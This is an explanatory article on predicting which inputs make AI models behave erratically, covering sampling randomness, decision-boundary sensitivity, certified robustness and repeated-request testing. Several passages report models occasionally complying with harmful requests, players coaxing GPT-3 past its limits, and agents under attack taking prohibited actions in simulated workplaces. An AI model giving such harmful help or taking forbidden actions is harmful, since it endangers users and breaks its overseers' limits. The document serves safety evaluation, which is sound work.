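# Detecting in advance which inputs make a model's behaviour hard to predict

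## What it means for a model's behaviour on an input to be hard to predict

An AI model can behave reliably on most inputs and erratically on a few. A chatbot may refuse nearly every dangerous request yet comply with one particular wording about half the time. A model that solves most algebra problems may solve a certain one on one attempt and fail it on the next, under identical conditions. Developers would like to find such inputs before they release a model, or at least before it answers. People use "hard to predict" to mean several different things, and how well developers can find these inputs depends on what they are trying to predict and when.

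An *input* here means everything the model receives before it answers. For a language model, this is the user's prompt and any instructions and documents that come with it. An *outcome* is the feature of the answer being studied, such as whether the model refused or whether it was right.

Much of this subject starts from a contrast between a model's loss and its specific abilities, drawn in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). Loss, the model's average error in predicting a broad body of text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters, so they can estimate it before training. Specific abilities don't follow such a curve. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion got 8% right, and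 the one with 175 billion got 80% right. The paper compares this to weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

Single inputs and outputs can be unpredictable too. Some behaviour stays unknown until someone submits an input that produces it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, for example, found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. The output can also be surprising even for a given input. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details.

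### From input to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example in which an assistant handling a refund request has only four possible next tokens. The tokens stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request, and their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

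*Temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of token. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between tokens and a high one narrows them. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 0.637 to 0.869. Raising it to 2 instead reduces that probability to 0.453 and increases the denial's from 0.019 to 0.079. *Greedy decoding*, which is usually what a temperature of zero means, always takes the most probable token and is intended to leave nothing to chance. At any other setting, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and at a temperature of 1 about one run in fifty would deny the refund.

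With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 possible sequences of twenty tokens. Each token drawn becomes part of the text on which the next one depends, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. Most of these differences do not matter for any given question. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the possible answers that share it. The full set of these probabilities is the *outcome distribution*, which is how often each outcome would occur if the same model answered the same input many times.

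Greedy decoding should reduce the distribution over outputs to a single output, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

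The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a long sum comes out slightly differently when the terms are added in another order, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that the order no longer varied with the load, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. The change slowed the model down, with a separate test on a smaller model taking 42 seconds instead of 26. More than a year later, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as ongoing and large enough to disrupt whole benchmark evaluations. Users also cannot always ask for greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic removed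 the sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7.

For someone sending requests to a commercial model, other people's traffic therefore acts as another source of chance. Whether it matters depends on the outcome being predicted. The 80 answers about Feynman differ in wording, but all give New York as his birthplace.

### One run, many runs and neighbouring inputs

A forecaster can try to predict the outcome of one run, the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs, or how that distribution changes between similar inputs. An input may make one of these easy to predict and another impossible.

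Take a behaviour with two possible outcomes, such as refusing a request or complying with it, and let *p* be the probability of refusal. The usual measure of how uncertain a single run is, given *p*, is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which runs from 0 bits, when the outcome is certain, to 1 bit, when it is a fair coin toss.

| Probability of refusal | Entropy | Best guess for one run | How often that guess is right |
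|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | either | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | refuses | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | complies | 99% |

When a model has a 0.5 probability of refusing an input, a forecaster outside the machine can't predict the result of a single run. (A computer's random draws come from a formula with a starting value, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that anyone who fixed that value and every other condition could replay the run exactly, but an outside forecaster has no such access.) A developer can still estimate the refusal rate to within about one percentage point by running the input 10,000 times. If a million users then send the same request, the number of refusals will almost certainly fall within 1,500 of half a million, so the developer can plan for that total with confidence even without being able to predict any one user's response.

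Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is harmful, so the rows for 0.99 and 0.01 have the same entropy even though they may call for very different responses. If the model complies with a request for help with a weapon once in a hundred runs, a forecast of "refuses" is right 99% of the time but misses every harmful case.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's success rate on a question and the result of a single run as separate things to predict. The success rate is the probability that a randomly sampled answer is correct, and the paper estimates it from the share of correct answers in repeated runs. For the single run, it records whether the answer from greedy decoding is correct. A model can have a success rate of 0.6 on a question and still fail it under greedy decoding, so neither measure can replace the other. Measuring the rate also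 takes more computation, and the team used 50 runs per question for small models but only 5 for a larger one. With a true rate of 0.5, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.07 with 50 runs and 0.22 with 5, so a forecast of the rate may look poor partly because the rate was measured imprecisely.

Neither of these numbers measures *sensitivity*, which is how much the outcome distribution changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose that two requests differ by one word, and the model refuses one of them 98% of the time and the other 2%. A developer who has tested both can easily predict what the model will do with each, but a developer who has tested only one and assumes that the other will go the same way will be wrong nearly every time. Sensitivity tends to be high near a decision boundary, where the most likely outcome switches from one to another. High entropy does not imply high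 sensitivity, because a model may refuse a request half the time however the user words it.

A forecast of a model's behaviour can be uncertain because the behaviour is random or because the forecaster knows too little. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds of refusal on two inputs. The model refuses the first half the time. It either always refuses or always accepts the second, but the forecaster doesn't know which. One test run settles the second case and leaves the odds on the first unchanged. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for this distinction: *aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that no amount of information removes, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited information or a limited predictor, so better ones can reduce it. Methods for detecting unpredictable inputs can at best reduce the epistemic part and report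 how large the aleatoric part is.

Predictability has little to do with how good a model is. Zhou and colleagues imagine a language model that sorts customer complaints into five departments. If it always picks a wrong department, its accuracy is 0, but a forecaster can correctly predict every time that it will be wrong. Predictability also depends on which outcome is being forecast, even for a model that picks at random. Zhou and colleagues put that model's predictability at 0.20, which seems to measure how often a forecaster could guess which department it will pick. A forecaster asked only whether the pick will be correct could say "no" every time and be right in four cases out of five.

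Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn the difference between consistent and scattered errors into a measurement. They put each question to a fixed model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that comes from consistently giving the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from answers that differ between attempts. Variance's share of the total error ranges from 0, when every error repeats, to 1, when every error is inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed high variance on a test question about disconnection, responding differently on nearly every attempt. A developer needs only one test to find an error that the model makes every time, but the same test can miss an occasional error, which may then appear after release.

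### Three meanings of "in advance"

*Before release*, a developer has the model and plenty of time but not the inputs that users will send. The developer can run the model repeatedly on any input the team thinks of and measure the distribution of outcomes. If the results are bad, the developer can still retrain the model, restrict its uses, or hold it back. The hard part is thinking of the right inputs, as the players of AI Dungeon showed.

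*Before the model has read the input*, but after the user has sent it, a separate predictor can examine the actual request and estimate how the model would do on it. Zhou and colleagues call this predictor an assessor. Their examples include a filter that rejects a prompt if the model seems likely to give an unsafe answer, and a data team that has four language models and sends each task to the cheapest one likely to get it right, or to none. The developer can act without running the main model, but it is too late to retrain that model for this user.

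How well an assessor can predict a model's failures depends on the pattern they follow. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads, so a simple formula can predict its failures well from the road's windingness alone. Others fail in patterns that no simple formula based on windingness and fog can capture. A buyer can't tell from the average success rate which kind of system they are getting.

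*After reading but before answering*, the network has processed the whole input but has not yet produced a token. At this point a predictor can use the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained small classifiers on these activations and used the forecasts to send each mathematics problem to a suitable model from a pool. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. A developer can also use such a forecast to give a hard problem more computation, pass it to a person, or have the system decline it.

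Another option at this stage is to ask the model itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its overall success rate. The experimenters had to switch off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons before it replies could have solved the task before giving its estimate. With reasoning models, a prediction is strictly in advance only if the predictor makes it before the reasoning starts.

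### Scoring a predictor

Researchers often score these predictors by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a run that succeeded, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Always predicting the more common outcome can produce high accuracy but not a high AUROC. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, a predictor that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 99% and an AUROC of 0.5.

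When outcomes are partly random, however, a score of 1 is out of reach. Suppose that half the inputs succeed with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3, and that a predictor gives every one of these rates exactly. Draw one successful run and one failed run at random. The success comes from the 0.7 group with probability 0.7, and the failure comes from the 0.3 group with probability 0.7, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of draws. In another 42% both runs come from the same group and tie, which adds 21 points. The total is an AUROC of 0.70, and no predictor limited to the input can do better. In general, if *m* is the average success rate and *D* the average difference between the rates of two inputs drawn at random, the ceiling is

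½ + D / (4m(1 − m)).

In the example *m* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.2, which again gives 0.70. The closer together the rates lie, the lower the ceiling.

Medical statistics has the same problem with risk scores for heart attacks and strokes. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores exactly matched their true risks. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around the middle, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 0.72 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and 0.93 when most of them were near 0 or 1. Researchers commonly label values like 0.67 "poor" or "moderate", but no score could have done better in that simulation.

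The ceiling complicates comparisons between predictors that run at different times. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) reports a test with four sampled answers per prompt. A predictor given only the prompt must assign the same probability to all four, so it cannot distinguish answers that show the behaviour from answers that do not. A classifier given the finished answers can score each one on its own. Some of the gap between the two AUROCs therefore reflects randomness in the model rather than a weak predictor.

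van Dalen recommends judging risk scores by *calibration* instead: of 100 patients with a stated risk of 25%, about 25 should have the event. For language models a more direct check is available. A patient either has the stroke or does not, and nobody can rerun the decade to see how often it would have happened. A developer can run the same input again as many times as the budget allows and compare the predicted rate with the measured one, input by input.

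## Distance to a decision boundary

A developer who has tested one input can still mispredict the model's behaviour on another that differs by a single word. Researchers often describe this risk in terms of the distance from an input to the nearest point where the behaviour changes.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. An image classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, dividing it into regions that meet at the *decision boundary*. On the boundary, two classes tie for most probable, so if there are only two classes, each has a probability of one half.

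The distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that produces a different label. This distance depends on how size is measured. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another common measure counts only the largest change to any single value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.01 is a change of 0.28 in Euclidean distance but only 0.01 by the largest-change measure.

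Finding the smallest change means searching in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers look for something easier to compute, such as the *margin*, the amount by which the winning class's score exceeds the runner-up's. A single run gives the margin, but in units of score. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would make every margin ten times larger without moving the boundary. Converting a margin into a distance also requires knowing how fast the scores change as the input moves.

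### Sensitivity as a slope

The *Jacobian* of a network at a given input is a table of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes, with the other inputs held still. Multiplying a small change in the input by this table gives approximately the change in the output, which can be large or almost zero depending on the direction of the input change. The Jacobian's *largest singular value* is the greatest factor by which the network stretches any tiny change, and it serves as a local version of sensitivity. If it is 3, a change of size 0.01 in the most effective direction moves the output by about 0.03.

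The effect of the layers multiplies. A network that stretches a change by a factor of 1.2 in each of 16 layers stretches it about 18 times in all, and one that shrinks it to 0.8 of its size in each layer leaves less than 3% of it. Physicists describe the same kind of growth in chaotic systems with Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which nearby states move apart. For a network with *L* layers and a largest singular value Λ, the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* is

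λ = (1/L) ln Λ.

It is positive where the network pulls some neighbouring inputs apart and negative where it draws all of them together. (Other researchers apply such exponents to the successive tokens of a generated text instead of the successive layers of a network.)

High sensitivity does not necessarily mark the decision boundary, even though the label changes there and the output might be expected to change fastest there. If it reliably did, a developer could compute the Jacobian at any input and flag the input when the value was high, without searching for the boundary.

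Early experiments supported the idea. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues trained small networks on 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle. In deep networks with few neurons per layer, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The team then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each to recognise handwritten digits, with 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster of images and larger around its edge.

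The digit images have 784 dimensions, so the decision boundary can't be plotted and the evidence is indirect. Images with larger exponents had a higher error rate and higher predictive uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged predictions of ten separately trained networks. When the researchers altered an image of a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent started low, rose towards the boundary and fell again on the other side.

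As Storm and colleagues widened the layers in the circle task, the ridges gradually disappeared, although the networks still separated the classes. The absence of a ridge therefore does not rule out a nearby boundary. The researchers suggest that a very wide network spreads its inputs over so many dimensions that the last layer can separate them without the hidden layers stretching the space at the boundary.

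Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, studied networks that treat depth as continuous time. To suppress the ridge, they penalized large exponents during training. The trained network still had a boundary between its two classes, but the ridge along it was much weaker.

### Where high sensitivity fails to mark the boundary

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when the ridge has to appear. Their simplest case has two equally common classes of points, scattered around two centres with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. The best possible boundary lies halfway between the centres. Let *r* be the distance from an input to that boundary, and let *a* be the distance between the centres divided by the variance of the spread. The logarithm of the odds between the classes is then *a* times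 *r*, so the probability of the class on the input's side is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ar)).

The slope of this curve is *a* p(1 − p), which is the same as

(a/4) sech²(ar/2),

where sech is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on both sides. The sensitivity of the output probability therefore peaks exactly on the boundary. A tiny network trained on 20,000 points came close to the formula, with an average peak of 0.507 where the theory gives 0.5.

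This success is of limited use because the sensitivity here depends only on *a* and *p*. Anyone who has read the probability off the network's output learns nothing more about the input from the Jacobian, since a probability near one half already shows that the input is near the boundary.

The ridge can also vanish in the *logit*, the raw score a classifier computes before it produces probabilities. How the logit varies depends on how training penalises errors. *Cross-entropy*, the usual rule for classifiers and language models, sets the penalty to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. In the two-class case, perfect training with cross-entropy produces a logit of *a* times *r*, a straight line with the same slope everywhere. Training the logit to match targets of −1 and 1 by squared error instead produces a curve that is steepest at the boundary.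 The table gives the values for *a* = 2, which occurs, for instance, when the centres are two units apart and the variance is 1.

| Distance to the boundary | Probability of the likelier class | Sensitivity of the probability | Sensitivity of the logit, cross-entropy | Sensitivity of the logit, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.07 |

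The boundary is in the same place under both training rules, but a developer would not find it by looking at the slopes of the cross-entropy logit.

Storm and colleagues measured their exponents in hidden layers, which can react strongly to changes that do not affect the output. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with two hidden values, only one of which affects the output. The hidden layer's sensitivity is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1, so it does not peak on the boundary. The sensitivity of the value that affects the output falls from 1 to 0.42 over the same distance, consistent with the claim that sensitivity is highest on the boundary.

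Ordinary training also produces such cases. The team trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then compared the hidden layer's sensitivity at each of 4,813 test points with its sensitivity at the nearest point on the boundary. Sensitivity was higher at the test point in 924 cases (19%). Additional training designed to concentrate sensitivity at the boundary cut that number to 6 and left accuracy unchanged at about 97%. A developer can therefore use training to give a network the ridge of high sensitivity along its boundary.

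With three or more classes, even the sensitivity of the output probabilities can be a misleading guide to how close an input is to a decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues place three class centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between classes A and B, both have the same probability *q*, which lies between one third and one half, and class C has the rest. When *q* is above about 0.379, sensitivity peaks on the boundary. Below that value, sensitivity rises as the input moves away from the boundary in either direction.

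The minimum occurs near the point where all three regions meet. The leading class has a probability of only a little over one third there. Probabilities tend to change fastest at one half, which the leading class reaches only some way inside its own region. For example, moving towards class A from a boundary point with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to a point with 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29 raises the sensitivity by about 7%. A detector that flagged high sensitivity would therefore rank the boundary input as safer, even though the smallest push can change its label.

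The direction of greatest stretch is a more reliable guide to the boundary than the amount of stretch. In all these two-class and three-class formulas for the output, it points straight across the boundary, even where the sensitivity is constant or at a minimum. A developer can use it to choose which way to search for the boundary, but not to estimate how far away the boundary is.

A natural fix is to combine slope and margin. For two classes, dividing the absolute value of the logit by its slope estimates how far the input would have to move for the logit to reach zero. This estimate is exact for the cross-entropy logit in the table. For the squared-error logit it is too large, at 1.8 for a true distance of 1 and 13.6 for a true distance of 2, because the slope is much gentler far from the boundary than closer to it.

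After the additional training in the crescent experiment, the median of this estimate rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which Panahi and colleagues count as improved robustness. But the training also penalised changes to the original logits, to keep the boundary in place, and made the slope fall off away from the boundary. A slope that falls off this way inflates the estimate, so some of the rise may not reflect a greater distance.

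### Guaranteed distances

A safe estimate of the distance has to allow for the steepest slope near the input. A *certified radius* is a distance within which a mathematical proof rules out any change of label, so the boundary is at least that far away. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that flips the label. A successful attack shows that the boundary is no farther away than that change. If a proof covers a radius of 0.3 and an attack succeeds at 0.5, the distance is between 0.3 and 0.5.

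The simplest proof uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number *K* that the slope never exceeds anywhere. For two classes separated by the sign of a score f(x), the score cannot reach zero within a distance of

|f(x)| / K.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid *K*, but usually one that is far too large. If each of sixteen layers can at most double a change, the product is 65,536, even though a change to a real input may never be doubled by every layer. Such a large *K* makes the certified radius close to zero.

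*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the problem by using networks that cannot amplify a change to their input. Their layers use operations such as rotations, shifts and absolute values, which keep *K* at 1. The largest of these networks has 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it labels 57.0% of test images correctly, including 41.2% with a proof that no change within a Euclidean distance of 36/255 can alter the label. A version trained for a radius of 1 labels 41.0% correctly, including 22.4% with a proof for that radius.

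These radii are small. On a brightness scale with 255 steps, a distance of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps in one colour value of one pixel, or less than a tenth of a step in each value if the change is spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Nearly 16% of the images get the right label but have no proof at the smaller radius. Some of them may lie close to a boundary, while for others the bound may be too loose, and the certificate alone does not show which explanation applies.

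The method does not carry over to existing language models. Most of them are *transformers*, a type of network that uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of its input. Hu and colleagues left out attention because they found no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

*Bound propagation* can handle networks that weren't designed for certification. The software starts with a range for every input value and calculates, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every possible result. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no input in the starting region can change the label. However, ranges lose information about how values depend on each other. If two neurons copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but calculating with the two ranges separately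 allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers. The leading tools reduce them by tracking linear relations between values and by splitting the region into smaller pieces, which takes much more computation.

An annual competition shows the size of network these tools are tested on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on problems with fixed time limits. Several of the image classifiers have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The largest has 138 million, and its problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Some other networks have tens of millions of parameters, but only two to five of their inputs vary, so the region to check is much simpler.

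Transformers are harder to verify. The designers of the competition's two transformer image classifiers deliberately cut them down to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The classifiers have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has about three million times as many.

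Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, so even a correct proof may not account for the rounding errors that matter very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input extremely close to a boundary can be classified differently depending on how the network is run. The organisers fixed the software version to make results reproducible. They also decided not to penalise tools for reporting a label change when the output fell short of the boundary by 0.0001 or less.

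*Randomised smoothing* uses only the classifier's outputs. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. Moving the input a little changes the mix of noisy copies only a little, so a small move cannot turn a large majority into a minority. The size of the majority therefore gives a certified radius within which the most common label stays the same. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and networks with bounded slopes currently give the best results for Euclidean distance.

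Because smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, it works for much larger models than bound propagation does. Its guarantee is statistical, since the software estimates the majority from a sample. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the input, so a developer who releases the original classifier has no guarantee about its boundary.

### What "near" means for text

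Unlike an image, a text cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, because its nearest neighbours differ from it by at least a character or a word. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a researcher can compute a Jacobian with respect to those numbers, but most of the points the Jacobian describes correspond to no text that a user could type.

A common substitute for Euclidean distance is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a twenty-token text has about a million neighbours that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two. Some of these can lie across a decision boundary even though they mean the same as the original. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which replacing one word with a synonym flips a language model's judgement of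 whether a text is positive or negative.

Smoothing can certify an edit distance by deleting words at random instead of adding noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a bound for this method. Let *d* be the chance that the software deletes any given word, *p* the share of shortened copies that receive the winning label, and *r* the number of substituted words. After the substitutions, the share for the same label is at least

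p − 1 + d^r.

The software deletes all *r* substituted words with probability d^r, and the remaining words are then the same as they would have been without the substitutions. The substitutions can change the result only in the other cases, so they can lower the majority label's probability, *p*, by at most 1 − d^r. The label is safe as long as the resulting lower bound, p − (1 − d^r), stays above one half. With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, the bound is 0.56 after four substitutions and 0.49 after five, so the certified radius is four words. With *d* = 0.5, the method cannot certify even one substitution, however large the majority.

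The guarantee therefore requires the classifier to work from a small part of the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of this approach on Yelp reviews, which average 134 words, so a deletion rate of 90% leaves about 13. The classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, had to assign one of five ratings. It was right 69% of the time without smoothing and 56% to 59% of the time with word deletion. The best average certified radius was 0.99 words, with wrongly classified reviews counted as zero. Each certificate took 4,000 runs on shortened copies, after 1,000 runs to choose the label. That much computation is manageable for a small classifier but heavy for a large language model.

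A larger radius is not always better for text. If a review contains the sentence "I would recommend this film," inserting "not" reverses the meaning with a one-word edit. A classifier with a certified radius of one edit at the original review must give both versions the same label, and one of the labels will be wrong if that sentence determines the correct label. An input that lies one word from a boundary may therefore be correctly placed. Conversely, a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning, which puts it far outside any radius that edit distance can certify. Huang and colleagues accordingly call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

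Researchers can try to measure meaning directly by using a language model to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers intended to place texts with similar meanings close together. They then compare the angles between the lists. This handles paraphrases better, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different embedding models disagree about which texts are close, especially in specialised fields. The measured distance therefore depends partly on the choice of embedding model.

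One set of problems in the verification competition combines embeddings with proofs. Its designers took questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and requests for medical advice. They generated variants of each sentence, from misspellings to full paraphrases, and turned them all into embeddings of 30 numbers. A tool then has to prove that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains the variants' embeddings. Ladner and colleagues list the classifier at about 4,000 parameters. The proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them match no sentence, and it may miss a paraphrase that nobody generated if its embedding falls outside the box. The proof also starts after the embedding step, so it doesn't show how the much larger embedding model might respond to a new wording.

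All these certificates concern classifiers, which give a label in one pass. Whether a chatbot refuses a request depends on a long series of sampled tokens, so the relevant boundary is where the most likely outcome of the sampling changes. Chatbot researchers therefore usually reword the request and count how often the outcome changes, instead of calculating a distance.

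## Answers that change when a request is repeated or reworded

If a chatbot refuses a request and then complies with a paraphrase of it, the new wording may have changed the outcome, or the model may have sampled different tokens the second time. A tester can tell which only by also repeating the original request unchanged. Repeating a request samples the distribution of outcomes for that wording, and rewording it shows whether the distribution changes when the meaning stays the same.

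### Repeating a request unchanged

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections for testing refusals. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

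Larsen's *stability index* for a request is the count of its most common label divided by the number of answers. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is

11 / 20 = 0.55.

A request that gets the same label every time scores 1, and Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. The index does not depend on which label is in the minority, so a request with 16 refusals and 4 full compliances scores exactly 0.8 and counts as stable, even though the model gave harmful help in one run out of five.

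The share of requests that received more than one label over the 20 runs ranged from 18% for Gemma to 28% for Qwen 3, and 7% to 12% of requests fell below 0.8. Some of these changes reflect the mix of temperatures. With the temperature fixed at 1, labels differed across five runs for 13% to 24% of requests. Under greedy decoding, they still differed for 5% to 12%. Llama's five greedy answers matched character for character on 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5's matched on only 18%, probably because of rounding.

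Some of the label changes came from the judge rather than the models. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. At that rate, the judge alone would produce about 51 label changes over all 876 requests, and Larsen counted 81. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to identical answers for only 1 of 643 requests. When Larsen merged the labels for partial answers and refusals, the average share of requests with a label change fell from 25% to 11%. The figures of 18% to 28% therefore overstate how often these models switch between refusing and helping.

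### Repeats on larger models

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model refused a benign or controversial request, Jordan put the request to it four more times in fresh conversations. Out of 4,518 model-request pairs, 399 (9%) drew both refusals and other answers, including 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Opus 5 and 105 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

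That count depends on the judges. It leaves out any request for which two judges disagreed about more than one of the four answers. In later conversations built on the 399 pairs, the judges agreed in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, about whether the model had complied, compared with 97% or more on the study's main set of questions. Judges seem to be least reliable on the borderline requests that a stability test is meant to find. Jordan also repeated only requests that a model had refused, so the test could not find those that a model accepted the first time but would usually refuse.

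Agents, which use tools over many steps, also behave differently when a test is repeated. For *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated workplaces, running each combination of scenario and attack ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol took a prohibited action in 3% of the combinations on a single run and in 11% at least once over ten runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 5% and 18%. The simulated user adapts to the agent's replies, so the agent does not receive exactly the same input each time.

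These figures also show that failures cluster in certain combinations. If every combination had the same 3% chance of failure, ten runs would expose a failure in 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, of combinations. The observed 11% implies that some combinations fail repeatedly while most fail rarely or never. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a coding agent built on the model GLM-5.1. Over five repeats, the agent passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed 1 every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 around a mean of 67.3 out of 100, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the agent almost deterministic.

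Some models are more consistent than others on the same requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to alter photographs of people and made each request five times. Google's Gemini gave consistent outcomes, while OpenAI's GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 Chat to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. The model refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 when the researchers repeated the test later. The model may not have changed between the two tests, because 6 refusals in 20 runs are compatible with any true refusal rate from about 12% to 54%.

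### What it costs to detect instability

Suppose that a model gives a minority outcome with probability *q* on each run. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)^n, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

For a 10% outcome this gives 28.4, which means 29 runs.

| Probability of the minority outcome | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs |
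|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 49% | 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 27% | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 14% | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 3% | 18% |

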